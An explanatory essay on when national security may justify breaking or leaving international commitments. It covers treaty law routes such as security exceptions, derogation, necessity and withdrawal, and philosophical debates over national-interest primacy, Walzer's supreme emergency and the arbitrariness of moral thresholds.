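# When National Security May Override International Commitments: Thresholds in Law, Ethics and AI Competition

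## What does it mean for security to override a commitment?

States make promises to one another about trade, weapons, borders, human rights and shared dangers. Sometimes a government announces that its security requires it to break one of these promises or leave the agreement that contains it. Whether it may do so is an old question in law and political ethics. The question has come up over debts, fisheries and nuclear weapons, and now comes up over advanced computer chips and artificial intelligence.

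A commitment here means an obligation that a state has accepted towards other states. National-interest primacy is the view that a state may, or even must, put its own interest before its commitments. In the unlimited version, any national interest is enough to justify this. The threshold version requires a state to keep its commitments unless a threat exceeds a stated level of gravity, likelihood or imminence, in which case the state may do what its security requires.

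When a government says that security overrides a commitment, it may mean that the commitment never covered the situation and so hasn't been broken, that the government broke the commitment but had a good excuse, or that the commitment has ended. Which of these it claims greatly affects what other states can demand of it afterwards.

### Treaties and political declarations

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) is the main code for making, interpreting and ending treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. Under Article 26, every treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Lawyers call this rule *pacta sunt servanda*, "agreements must be kept". Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. A security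 statute that conflicts with a treaty therefore does not change the state's duty to its treaty partners.

Article 26 has no exception for security or anything else. A state that wants a security exception has to find it in the particular treaty, in the Convention's later articles on ending and suspending treaties, or in customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

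Governments make many international promises outside treaties, in declarations, joint statements and memoranda that they mean to honour without being legally bound by them. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists that drafts and clarifies international law, is working out how to distinguish these agreements from treaties. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026) presents the first draft conclusions of the Commission's drafting committee, which defines a non-binding agreement as a written one that does not, as such, create rights or obligations or have other binding effects under international law. Whether an agreement is binding depends on what the participants intended. A title such as "memorandum of understanding" does not settle this, and a sentence in the text declaring the agreement non-binding is "normally sufficient" but can fail, for instance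 where other provisions contradict it. Some members wanted such a sentence to create a presumption that the agreement does not bind, while others objected that this would let governments freely disown a text whose other provisions read like a treaty.

A state that abandons a political declaration breaks no treaty, so it needs no legal excuse. It may still lose trust, and it may have acted wrongly by breaking its word. The legal rules described below apply only to binding commitments, but the moral argument applies to political declarations as well.

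### Five routes out of a treaty duty

Suppose several neighbouring states sign a treaty promising never to restrict grain sales to one another. War breaks out nearby, and one exporter begins to fear for its own food supply. It has up to five ways to depart from its promise.

A treaty may contain a security exception, a clause under which action taken to protect security does not breach the treaty. The best-known example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). An exporter that meets the terms of such a clause can stop selling without breaching the treaty.

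A treaty may instead allow derogation, which means that a state can, by giving notice, temporarily suspend some of its treaty duties during a public emergency. Derogation clauses appear mainly in human rights treaties. A clause like this in the grain treaty would let the exporter suspend its sales promise until the emergency passed, while its other promises remained in force.

If the treaty has neither clause, the exporter can still stop selling and plead necessity. This customary-law defence excuses a breach if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. The exporter has still broken a binding promise, but if the defence succeeds, it is not legally responsible for the breach.

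General treaty law also allows parties to suspend or terminate the treaty itself. The grounds include the agreement of all the parties, a serious breach by another party, the destruction of something indispensable to performing the treaty, and an unforeseen fundamental change of circumstances.

Finally, the exporter can withdraw, usually under the treaty's exit clause. Some treaties, mainly on arms control, have a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave when extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

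Under Article 42 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can end, suspend or leave a treaty only by applying the treaty's own terms or the Convention's. If a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and even then the state must give at least twelve months' notice. A state must also normally withdraw from the whole treaty, so the grain exporter cannot leave the one article that troubles it and keep the rest unless the treaty provides for that or the other parties agree.

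Necessity belongs to a separate body of law, on the responsibility of states for wrongful acts. In its commentary on the articles it adopted on that subject in 2001, the International Law Commission (2007) used the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France to distinguish this law from treaty law. The tribunal applied treaty law to decide whether the treaty was still in force, and the law of responsibility to decide what followed from breaking it. Excuses such as necessity protect a state against a claim but leave the treaty in force, which the Commission describes as operating "as a shield rather than a sword". A security exception, by contrast, limits the duty itself, so a state acting inside the exception has no breach to excuse.

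### The four settings of a threshold

Every rule that lets security override a commitment above some threshold must specify four things: what the threat must endanger, how likely and imminent it must be, who decides whether it qualifies, and what the state still owes afterwards. Rules that sound similar can differ on all four points.

Legal tests differ widely on what a threat must endanger before a state can set aside a commitment. The International Law Commission declined to list the "essential interests" that necessity can protect, since these depend on all the circumstances, and its examples go well beyond military danger. One is a Russian decree of 1893 that banned seal hunting in an area of the high seas to save a fur seal population from extermination. The bar for derogation is much higher. Under the Siracusa Principles, an expert statement on limiting and suspending civil and political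 rights, a threat to "the life of the nation" must affect the whole population and at least part of the territory. It must also endanger people's physical integrity, the state's independence or territory, or the basic working of the institutions that protect rights.

How likely a danger is and how near it is are separate questions, though the word "imminent" tends to blur them. Article 62 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention, on fundamental change of circumstances, is the strictest, since the change must already have occurred. Under the Siracusa wording, a state may derogate only if the danger is actual or imminent. A state pleading necessity must establish the peril objectively, not merely fear that it is possible, although a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain to arrive. An enormous danger that is remote and merely possible meets none of these tests, and much of the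 argument about new technologies concerns such dangers.

Who decides may matter more than either of the first two settings. A clause is self-judging when the invoking state decides, wholly or in part, whether the clause's conditions hold. Necessity is at the other end, because the invoking state is not the sole judge. That state also bears the burden of justifying its conduct, partly because it is often the only one that knows the facts.

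Derogation lies somewhere between the two. The Human Rights Committee monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and its *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001) sets out how derogation works under that treaty. A government must officially proclaim the emergency, keep each measure to what the situation strictly requires, and immediately tell the other parties which provisions it has suspended and why. The Committee then makes its own assessment, which depends on the information it receives. It recorded that governments had not always sent these notices, and that it had sometimes learned of an emergency only in passing, while reading a state's regular report.

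The general procedure for ending or suspending treaties is slower and, at its last stage, weaker. Under Article 65 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention, a state that relies on one of the Convention's grounds must notify the other parties of its proposed action and its reasons, then normally wait at least three months. It therefore cannot lawfully stop performing as soon as it announces that circumstances have changed, except perhaps in a case of special urgency. If another party objects, the two sides must seek a peaceful settlement. If they have not reached one after twelve months, either can ask for a conciliation commission, but its conclusions do not bind them, so the state may never face a binding ruling on whether it was right. Disputes about peremptory norms, the rules from which no departure is allowed, can go to the International Court of Justice instead.

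The last setting, what the state still owes, is easy to overlook, because public argument tends to stop at whether the state could act at all. The answer varies with the route:

| Route | What happens to the duty | What the state still owes |
|---|---|---|
| Security exception | It does not reach the conduct | Whatever conditions the clause attaches |
| Derogation | Part of it pauses | Every duty it has not suspended, notice when the emergency ends, and full performance again |
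| Necessity | It continues, and the state has an excuse for the breach | Performance as soon as the peril passes, and possibly compensation |
| Suspension | It pauses | No act that would obstruct a resumption |
| Termination or withdrawal | It ends for the future | Obligations that had already arisen under the treaty |

A state that invokes necessity may still owe compensation because otherwise, as the International Law Commission observed, it could shift the burden of defending its own interests onto a state that had done nothing wrong. In the grain case, an exporter with a valid plea of necessity might still have to compensate the neighbours that went without. The Commission did not specify when compensation is payable and left that for the states concerned to agree.

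Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that leaves a treaty remains bound by any duty in it that international law also imposes independently. A government that withdrew from a treaty against torture, for example, would still be bound by the customary prohibition of torture.

### A ladder of thresholds

The standards that states, courts and philosophers have proposed run roughly from the most permissive to the most demanding:

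1. Any national interest: the unlimited form of national-interest primacy.
2. An essential security interest as the state itself sees it: fully self-judging security exceptions.
3. Such an interest in listed circumstances, such as war: security exceptions on the model of GATT Article XXI.
4. Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest: the defence of necessity.
5. A threat to the life of the nation: derogation from human rights treaties.
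6. Jeopardy to the state's supreme interests: withdrawal clauses, chiefly in arms control.
7. The survival of the state: arguments about last-resort self-defence, and what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls a supreme emergency, an imminent danger, of an unusual and horrifying kind, to a political community's existence.
8. Never: peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide.

This ladder is a tool for comparing arguments, and no treaty or court has adopted it as a scale. The rungs come from different bodies of law, and partly from ethics, and they address different questions. The third rung determines whether a trade measure is a breach, the fourth whether a breach is excused, and the sixth whether a party may leave altogether. A state can therefore find it harder to justify a short lapse than a permanent exit. If a treaty allows any party to leave on a year's notice, a state needs no threat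 to leave, but it may need a grave and imminent peril to justify one month of non-performance while it remains a party.

The order of the middle rungs is also open to dispute. "Supreme interests" sounds graver than "the life of the nation", but if the withdrawing state judges its own supreme interests, that test may restrain it less than "the life of the nation" does when a committee reviews the claim. A single doctrine can also move between rungs over time. In an early twentieth-century arbitration between Russia and the Ottoman Empire over late Ottoman debt payments, the tribunal would have excused non-payment only if paying had been "self-destructive" for the state, which is the test on the seventh rung. The International Law Commission treats the case as an ancestor of the modern plea of necessity, which is on the fourth rung.

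A state that may override one treaty on security grounds is still bound by its others. The Human Rights Committee holds that a government may not use an emergency under the Covenant to justify breaking its other international obligations. Some rules are also written for emergencies. According to *Necessity (as a defence)*, an entry in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross, states wrote the laws of war for extreme situations, so they cannot plead necessity for breaking one of these laws unless a particular rule expressly allows it.

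The top rung depends on the duty, however large the danger is. Article 53 of the United Nations' Vienna Convention defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as allowing no derogation. A treaty is void if it conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it. Certain treaty rights have similar protection. The Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* allows no derogation from the right to life, even in armed conflict or another emergency that threatens the life of the nation, so a government that has fully met the fifth rung's test is still bound by that right.

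## Is the national interest alone enough to set a commitment aside?

At the lowest threshold, a state may break a commitment simply to gain an advantage, even if it faces no threat. The philosopher Allen Buchanan's *In the national interest* (2005) examines two versions of this position. Under the Obligatory Exclusivity Thesis, the national interest alone ought always to determine a state's foreign policy. Under the weaker Permissible Exclusivity Thesis, the national interest alone may always determine it, and a state may rank every other value lower. Buchanan counts a state's treaties and its attitude to international law as part of its foreign policy, so both theses apply to commitments.

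Suppose a trade treaty has become slightly more expensive to keep than to break. A government that accepts the obligatory thesis must break it, while one that accepts only the permissible thesis may keep or break it. Parsons explains in *Review of “In the national interest” by Allen Buchanan* that Buchanan concentrates on the permissible thesis because it is less demanding and so should be easier to defend. If the permissible thesis fails, so does the obligatory one, because a state may do whatever it ought to do. The permissible thesis also leaves open what the national interest consists of. It would therefore allow a strong military power to attack a weak and peaceful country whenever doing so served its national interest, and anyone who holds the thesis needs a good argument for accepting this.

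### Morgenthau's defence

The international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau called the national interest "the one guiding star, one standard thought, one rule of action". In *The Reality of the National Interest*, Morgenthau (1980) argued that a rational foreign policy has to assume an objective national interest. Without one, he argued, there would be only opinions, and whoever had the power to make theirs prevail would decide. He conceded that special interests had often passed off their own aims as the nation's.

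Kiyono's *A Study on the Concept of the National Interest* reconstructs what the national interest contains, mainly from Morgenthau's early articles. The fixed part is every nation's need to protect its physical, political and cultural identity against others, and as long as the world consists of nations, survival is "the last word in world politics". The rest varies with circumstances, public opinion and party politics. Morgenthau wanted leaders to distinguish the two so that they would not exhaust the country's resources on optional aims presented as necessary.

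Morgenthau also defended the national interest on moral grounds. He argued that no international society can protect a nation, so each nation has a duty to protect itself. An individual may die for a principle such as freedom, but in his view a state may not let that principle get in the way of national survival, which is also a moral principle. In a letter that appears in *Oppenheim's realism and the morality of the national interest* (2001), the political philosopher Felix Oppenheim disagreed, describing the pursuit of national interest as a practical necessity and not a moral duty. If states had no alternative, there would be nothing to justify. But governments sometimes keep agreements that disadvantage them, so they evidently have a choice.

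Morgenthau's reasons are strongest when a state's survival is at stake and much weaker otherwise. The absence of a world protector explains why a state might break a treaty that would destroy it, but not why it might break one to get cheaper steel. The wider realist tradition has the same gap. According to García-Gibson's *Guns or Food*, realists put national security ahead of moral aims because acting morally towards others is too dangerous in a world without a common authority. That reason doesn't cover the many national interests that have nothing to do with danger. Morgenthau himself also wrote, in a passage Kiyono quotes, that some moral rules "interpose an absolute barrier" to expedient policies.

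Morgenthau (1950), in *The Mainsprings of American Foreign Policy*, urged Americans to relearn the statecraft of their republic's first decade, with Alexander Hamilton as his model. In 1793 revolutionary France was at war with much of Europe. The United States had treaties with France, including a guarantee of its West Indian islands, but President Washington declared neutrality. In Morgenthau's account, Hamilton asked whether a nation must sacrifice its security, or even its existence, to treaty obligations and gratitude, and answered with a flat no.

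Hamilton's own words are more guarded. In *Pacificus No. IV*, Hamilton (1793) recommended following the national interest "as far as justice and good faith permit". He argued against the idea that Americans owed France a sacrifice out of gratitude, but he treated good faith between nations as "sacred" and insisted that neutrality was compatible with the treaties.

### Leaders as trustees

Buchanan attacks two arguments for the permissible thesis. One is the fiduciary argument, that leaders are trustees who hold power on their citizens' behalf, since a government spends its citizens' money and can risk their lives. A trustee has to serve the beneficiaries and cannot give away their property to satisfy a private conscience. On this view, leaders must do whatever most advances the national interest and break any treaty that stands in the way. Hamilton argued more mildly that a nation has less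 room than an individual to be generous at its own expense, because its government's decisions affect millions of people, most of them perhaps not yet born.

The philosopher Luke Hunt (2014), in *The Global Ethics of Helping and Harming*, recounts Buchanan's reply that someone who becomes your guardian, doctor or financial adviser keeps all the moral duties they had before. For example, a parent has special duties to a dying child, but may not kill another family's child to get a liver for a transplant.

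To avoid this problem, the defender needs a premise that removes duties to outsiders. The version Buchanan attacks takes one from Thomas Hobbes's picture of life without government. Parsons lists its conditions: no world sovereign enforces peace, states are about equal in power, and each cares mainly about survival. Under these conditions, each state does best by dominating the others before they dominate it, and moral rules do not apply. Buchanan objects that states cooperate on many matters unrelated to military survival. They are also far from equal in power. For example, a large state's survival is seldom at stake when it breaks a fishing agreement with a small one.

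Hunt thinks Buchanan attacks a weak version of the trustee theory, since the theory does not need Hobbes and can accept that trustees have some duties to outsiders. The comparison with a trustee supports keeping commitments, because a trustee who signs a contract for a trust binds the trust, and the next trustee inherits the contract. Thomas Jefferson, then Secretary of State, made much the same point about the French treaties in April 1793, in an opinion reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Jefferson-Hamilton Debate*. He argued that the treaties were between two nations, not with "Louis Capet", the deposed king, and so survived the change of government.

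A trustee's authority also has limits. Jefferson quoted the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel, who held that a treaty ruinous to the state is void because no ruler has the power to promise the state's destruction. Vattel did not think mere disadvantage voided a treaty. If a nation could escape a bargain because it was harmful, he wrote, "there would be nothing firm in the contracts of nations". The trustee argument therefore implies a duty to keep commitments unless they would ruin the state.

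A related theory holds that a state exists only to benefit its own citizens. Buchanan objects that this theory cannot explain why states must intervene against genocide abroad. Arvan writes in *In Defense of Discretionary Association Theories of Political Legitimacy* that Buchanan distinguishes two versions of the theory. In the simple version, the state must always serve its citizens' best interests. In the democratic version, it pursues the preferences they have expressed democratically. The difference matters for treaties, because citizens may want their country to keep its word even when doing so is to their disadvantage.

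### When every state looks after itself

Defenders of the instrumental argument accept that foreigners matter morally, but hold that everyone, or nearly everyone, will do best if each state pursues only its own interest, much as buyers and sellers in a market can benefit one another without trying to. Parsons finds two unstated premises in Morgenthau's version: societies have incompatible moralities, and a state that lets morality guide its policy will try to impose its own morality on others.

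Buchanan answers that in a great many cases, a state that pursues only its own interest harms people elsewhere. He also thinks that human rights give states enough common ground to act morally without imposing one nation's values. Hunt doubts that this common ground includes democracy, which Buchanan counts as a human right. Whoever is right, the worry about moral imperialism has little force against treaties, because a state that keeps a treaty is following terms the other side accepted.

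Another difficulty is that states can all lose when each does what is best for itself. Suppose two grain exporters have a bad year. If both keep selling, each gets a benefit of 3. If only one restricts its sales, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both restrict, each gets 2. Each exporter does better by restricting whatever the other does, since 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 1, so two purely self-interested exporters both restrict and get 2 each instead of 3. A treaty can secure the better result for both, but only if neither treats a gain of 1 as reason enough to break it.

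A defender of self-interest will point out that states deal with each other repeatedly. If one exporter cheats and the other restricts sales in every later year, the cheater gains 1 now and loses 1 each year afterwards. If it values each year's benefit at a fraction *d* of the same benefit a year earlier, its future losses total *d*/(1 − *d*). This is at least 1 whenever *d* is one half or more, so a patient state keeps the treaty out of self-interest.

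This is a good reply, and it probably explains a lot of ordinary compliance. But it fails when cheating is hard to detect, when the relationship is about to end, or when the partner is too weak to retaliate, so self-interest protects the weakest partners least.

### Hunt's objection

Hunt objects that Buchanan rejects the permissible thesis without a principled way to balance the national interest against duties to help other countries, though Hunt does not defend the thesis as it stands. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, most people agreed that rich states should send aid. Yet preventable deaths in poor countries soon outnumber the deaths from any single disaster. If the tsunami created a duty to help, it is hard to say why the preventable deaths that occur every week do not, and if they do, the duty has no obvious end.

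Buchanan answers that no state has to bear an excessive cost. He draws on the philosopher Liam Murphy, who argues that nobody has to give more than they would if everybody did their part. Under that rule, a state that had already given its fair share would owe nothing after a new earthquake. Buchanan therefore adds exceptions. One requires a state to prevent a great injustice even if the cost is above its fair share, as long as it is not "excessive". He concedes that he has no principled account of what makes a cost excessive.

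Hunt suggests that one could hold a weaker thesis, that a state may let its own interest determine its foreign policy as long as it respects certain minimal duties not to harm others. Hunt suspects that this may not differ fundamentally from Buchanan's moderate view, except on duties to help.

The objection is persuasive about aid, Hunt's subject, but less so about treaties. A duty to relieve suffering has no natural limit, whereas a treaty usually states what each party owes and to whom. Hamilton contrasted gratitude with good faith for this reason, calling the obligations of good faith "definite and positive". With treaties, the problem returns only in deciding how much a state must lose before it may stop meeting its obligations.

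Hunt's weaker thesis also protects fewer commitments than it seems to. On Hunt's definition, a state's action harms another people if it leaves one of their welfare interests worse off than if the state had not acted, violates their moral right to that interest, lacks their consent, and is unjustified partly because of the damage. Hunt limits welfare interests to what people need to stay alive. A state that broke an agreement on food or medicine might well cause harm in this sense. One that broke a tariff or weapons-inspection agreement usually would not, at least not directly. Any duty to keep agreements like these has to come from the promise itself.

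### Do promises between states bind morally?

*The Limits of International Law* (2005), by the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, argues that states have no moral duty to obey international law and explains their compliance mainly by their interests. On this view, breaking a treaty is still illegal and may be imprudent, but its illegality does not make it morally wrong. States would not need to meet a moral threshold before breaking a treaty, because there would be no moral duty for a threat to override.

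David Rubin's *High, Dry and Allied* (2026), a study of the duty to defend an ally, discusses a related position. On what Rubin calls the Hobbesian View, this duty may technically exist, but a state is always justified in breaching it. Rubin replies that this does not follow even if states should care only about power and survival, because honouring an alliance is sometimes the best way to secure both. Rubin also holds that states do have other duties, and points out that the ethics of war would make little sense if they had none.

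The positive case for a duty begins with consent. The state could have refused the commitment, and by accepting it gave its partner a claim. Vattel thought a promise confers "a perfect right to require the thing promised", so that breaking it is as unjust as robbery. Jefferson answered the worry that states are not moral agents by deriving their duties from those of individuals. He argued that people bring their moral duties with them when they form a nation, and that the nation's duties to other nations are the sum of its members' duties.

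Some cases of consent are hard to judge, though. Hunt considers the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which many critics blame for putting medicines out of poor people's reach. Poor countries accepted it, but the philosopher Thomas Pogge argues that their negotiators didn't understand it, that they lacked bargaining power, and that some of their rulers had no right to speak for the population. Hunt gives little weight to the first two points, since people remain bound by contracts they made carelessly or from a weak position. The point about illegitimate rulers is harder to answer, because a dictator's promise is poor evidence that the population accepted anything.

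Reliance fills some of this gap. Rubin notes that an ally entrusts its military security to its partner. A country that relies on a defence pact may buy fewer weapons and seek fewer other allies, and if its partner then fails to defend it, it is worse off than if it had never had the pact. The promise helped to cause that loss, whatever one thinks about the consent of later generations. Together, consent and reliance make a convincing case that most commitments carry some moral weight. The case is weakest for an agreement that an illegitimate government made and nobody has yet relied on.

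### The threshold version defined

The moral weight of a commitment can have limits. Rubin imagines that China is at war with the United States and credibly threatens massive nuclear retaliation against South Korea if it joins in. South Korea has promised to defend the United States, but its help would make almost no difference, and most of its 52 million people could die. Rubin concludes that South Korea would be justified in staying out, and rejects the view that an ally may never breach its duty. If mere advantage is too little to release a state and requiring impossibility is too strict, the threshold must lie somewhere between the two.

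The threshold version of national-interest primacy has two parts:

1. Below the threshold, the commitment binds, even if keeping it costs the nation more than breaking it would.
2. Once a threat reaches the threshold, and keeping the commitment would prevent the state from meeting that threat, the state may depart from the commitment as far as it needs to.

The threshold version differs from simply weighing the nation's losses against the promise. Under unlimited national-interest primacy, a state may break a promise whenever keeping it would leave the nation worse off overall. Under a weighing view, it may do so whenever that net loss outweighs the promise. Under the threshold version, the size of the loss does not decide the matter, and the state must keep its promise unless it faces a threat of the required kind. A grain exporter that loses a fortune by selling at the agreed price must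 go on selling, because it faces no such threat. If its own people face famine, it may hold back the grain they need.

A threshold can also set separate minimums for gravity, likelihood and imminence, as Jefferson's did. According to his opinion, Hamilton had argued that the United States could renounce or suspend the French treaties because France's new government might turn out to be dangerous. Jefferson answered that the danger must be "great, inevitable & imminent", and that a possible danger was never enough: "If possibilities would avoid contracts, there never could be a valid contract." Such a test gives different results from one based on expected losses. A one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths has the same expected toll as the certainty of ten thousand, but only the certain loss could pass Jefferson's test. This leaves open how high to set the minimums and whether any particular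 line is arbitrary.

Under the definition, a state "may" depart from a commitment, so it is also free to keep its word and accept the danger. Some arguments support the stronger claim that it must depart. Vattel thought a nation had a duty to preserve itself, and leaders, as trustees for their citizens, have less freedom to accept danger than people who risk only their own lives. Rubin doubts that South Korea's leaders could responsibly enter the war unless their citizens had explicitly consented to the risk. So leaders may have a duty to depart from a commitment that the nation itself is free to keep, depending on what its citizens have agreed to.

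A state that is permitted to depart from a commitment may still owe something afterwards. Jefferson allowed a state to withhold only the dangerous part of a treaty, in this case the guarantee of the islands, and left France free to decide whether to end the rest. He also thought the state might owe compensation, as the International Law Commission later said of states that invoke necessity. The amount owed could be measured by estimating how much difference America would have made in the war.

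A partner's own conduct can change what a state still owes it. In another of Rubin's cases, Greece plans to provoke a Turkish attack so that its ally France will have to fight a war for Greek territorial aims. France protests, but Greece does not change course. Rubin argues that France may then refuse to help, even if French survival is not at stake, because Greece has exploited the alliance and forfeited its claim to help until it gives up the plan. A partner that has behaved properly has a much better claim to compensation when a state puts its own safety first.

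## How high should the threshold be, and is any line arbitrary?

The threshold version of national-interest primacy must specify how high the threshold is. Philosophers have debated such thresholds mostly in the ethics of war, where the duty at stake is not to kill civilians deliberately. That duty is far graver than a duty to keep a tariff low. If even that duty gives way at some point, treaty duties presumably do too, though not necessarily at the same point.

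### Walzer's supreme emergency

Michael Walzer set out the idea of supreme emergency in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He argued that armies may not deliberately attack civilians, even if doing so would help them win a just war. He allowed an exception only when a danger is both imminent and horrifying, which rules out remote horrors and ordinary defeats that are about to happen. In most defeats a country loses territory, money or prestige, and Walzer thought a government had to accept such losses if it could avoid them only by killing innocent people. Bellamy, in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war* (2004), points out that "imminent" here means both that the danger is present and real and that it leaves leaders with no alternative.

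Walzer's test case is the British bombing of German cities in the Second World War. In June 1940, British orders required bomber crews to aim at identified targets. By November, after a German raid on Coventry, crews had orders to aim at the centre of a city, and by early 1942 they were aiming at built-up areas instead of the dockyards or factories nearby. Part of the reason was poor accuracy. A 1941 study found that, of the aircraft that managed to attack their target, only a third dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Bombers were also the only offensive weapon Britain then had against Germany.

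Walzer described the choice as wagering a certain crime, the killing of innocent people, against an immeasurable evil, a Nazi victory. He thought leaders may override the rights of the innocent if they have looked for other ways out and found none, because they cannot sacrifice their countrymen to uphold the moral law, though they might sacrifice themselves. The victims keep their rights, so the leaders still bear guilt for what they do. Walzer thought this reasoning held from the fall of France in the summer of 1940 until the summer of 1942, by which time the Soviet Union and the United States had opened other ways to win. Most of the German civilians killed in the bombing died after that, and he thought nothing justified their deaths.

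Walzer also refused to extend the exception to Hiroshima. American officials argued that the atomic bomb would prevent the enormous death toll of an invasion. But an invasion was necessary only because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender, and Walzer thought it should have tried negotiating first. A government that could remove a danger by giving up an optional aim does not face an emergency in his sense. The same condition applies outside war. When a government says its security requires it to break a treaty, the breach may be necessary only for a policy that the government could change.

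### How grave must the danger be?

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls justified the supreme emergency exemption by the danger that Nazism posed to civilised life everywhere and to constitutional democracy. Bellamy notes that Rawls used the exemption to condemn the atomic attacks on Japan. Walzer, with some hesitation, also allowed it to a single nation facing enslavement or extermination. Waldron (2020), in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the stakes must be the extinction of a society or of a whole civilisation. If only a threat to civilisation counts, almost no national security claim could qualify, however real the danger to the nation.

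Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, finds that Walzer's descriptions of a supreme emergency range from a threat to morality itself down to a threat to the "survival and freedom" of one political community. Primoratz rejects both. He cannot make sense of a threat to morality itself, because people went on reasoning morally even in Nazi and Soviet camps. "Survival and freedom" might mean only the state's political independence. Losing that is deplorable, but in his view it does not justify killing and maiming civilians on a large scale.

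Henry Shue similarly distinguishes a physical emergency, in which a people faces extermination or enslavement, from a political one, in which it faces the loss of its independence. He accepts that the first might count but denies that the second does. Primoratz sets an even higher threshold. He excludes enslavement because an enslaved people, unlike an exterminated one, can hope to become free again. He accepts only extermination and the violent expulsion of a whole people from its land, which he calls moral disasters.

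Primoratz also requires very strong reasons to believe that attacking civilians will work and that nothing else will. On this point he rejects Walzer's wager, which he thinks gives full weight to the enormity of the threat but too little to that of the means. Elsewhere he has called the bombing of German cities an unmitigated atrocity.

Bellamy would keep the ban on targeting civilians absolute, partly because he thinks the standard example of a supreme emergency, Britain in 1940, fails on its facts. Britain had substantial help from Australia, Canada and India, so it was not alone, and attacking military targets was often the better strategy. This factual objection is the more damaging one for anybody who wants to apply the idea elsewhere, because scholars with access to the archives still disagree about whether Britain faced a supreme emergency. A government's claim to be in one, made at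 the time and on secret evidence, therefore deserves considerable suspicion.

Another critic, Brian Orend, thinks that leaders who kill civilians in a supreme emergency do wrong but that we may excuse them, as we might excuse a terrified person who grabs a bystander as a shield. Primoratz answers that governments deliberate before they act, as committees did when they weighed the bombing of Germany against the alternatives and chose it. Officials also prepare most decisions to break a treaty over weeks or months, so duress is rarely a convincing excuse for breaking one.

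### Could an enemy use the same rule?

Waldron also considers whether supreme emergency applies neutrally, so that an enemy could invoke it too. This problem gets worse the more loosely the threat is described. If the test is a threat to "our way of life", either side passes it whenever it is frightened enough. Primoratz reports the philosopher Stephen Nathanson's argument that many Americans would have called their situation after the attacks of 11 September 2001 a supreme emergency, although it came nowhere near Walzer's criterion. Supporters of the attackers probably saw the United States as a threat to everything decent in their own lives.

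A narrower test helps because outsiders can look for evidence that a people is being exterminated, but both sides can still invoke the exception. If a community's survival justifies it, it is hard to see why an aggressor state's civilians should have a weaker claim when they face extermination themselves. Any threshold for overriding treaties also applies to both sides. If a government may leave an arms agreement because a rival's growing strength alarms it, the rival may leave for the same reason, and neither has grounds to complain about the other.

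Waldron himself thinks Walzer was considering what happens, and what ought to happen, when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints on fighting are no longer viable. On that reading, Walzer was not proposing to change the laws of war, so there is no rule for an enemy to invoke. This may be the right way to think about the bombing of cities, but it is less useful for treaties, because drafters have to decide the exceptions in advance.

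### The arbitrariness objection

Walzer's position is a form of threshold deontology, the view that a duty binds regardless of the consequences until they become bad enough. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, someone may not torture an innocent person to save two others, but may do so to save a thousand. The view appeals to people who think it is wrong to sacrifice one person to save two, but fanatical to let a city die rather than break a rule.

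It is hard to explain why a thousand lives should be enough when nine hundred are not. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's basic worry was that thresholds are ad hoc, because deontologists add them to escape embarrassing cases and nothing else in their theory supports them. He also found that they produce odd results just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is a thousand lives and 999 people are in danger. A rescuer who may not yet kill an innocent person to save them could put one more person in danger and so make the killing permissible. Similarly, if a treaty lets a grain exporter hold back supplies only in a famine, a government slightly short of one could let its reserves run down until it qualifies. A treaty threshold therefore has to exclude dangers that a state brings on itself in order to use it.

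The philosopher Anthony Ellis develops the objection furthest, in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. Terrorists threaten to kill their hostages unless you murder someone. Most threshold deontologists would say that you may not do it to save one hostage but may do it to save 400, so the answer must change somewhere in between. Ellis argues that the following four claims then seem true but cannot all be:

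1. There is some number of hostages at which the murder becomes right.
2. Nobody can specify that number in a way that isn't arbitrary.
3. The number marks the boundary between right and wrong.
4. The boundary between right and wrong cannot be arbitrary.

He thinks the problem arises because the two sides of the comparison have no common measure. For a deontologist, murder is wrong in itself, not because of its results, so no quantity of bad results obviously corresponds to it. He contrasts this with a driver who speeds along an empty road to get a heart patient to hospital. Speed limits exist to prevent death and injury, and the driver breaks the limit for the same reason, so we know roughly how to compare the risk of speeding with the benefit to the patient.

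### Replies to the objection

The most popular reply is that a boundary can be vague without being arbitrary. No exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, murder might be clearly wrong if it saves one hostage, clearly permissible if it saves 400, and unclear for some numbers in between.

Ellis accepts that the change could be gradual but thinks the difficulty remains. Someone who puts the change roughly between 50 and 60 hostages has as much to explain as someone who puts it at exactly 57, and a third person could just as well say between 7 and 20. Nearly all speakers agree roughly where red turns into orange, and that settles the boundary between the colours, but he argues that agreement cannot settle a moral boundary because a person must be able to judge that their whole group is wrong.

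Ellis is right that vagueness does not tell us where the borderline cases lie, but reasons can still narrow their range. When Primoratz excludes the loss of independence, he compares kinds of harm by their enormity and by whether they are reversible, without needing a number. A threshold that names a kind of harm is easier to defend than one that counts deaths, although borderline cases still require counting, for example to decide how many deaths amount to the extermination of a people.

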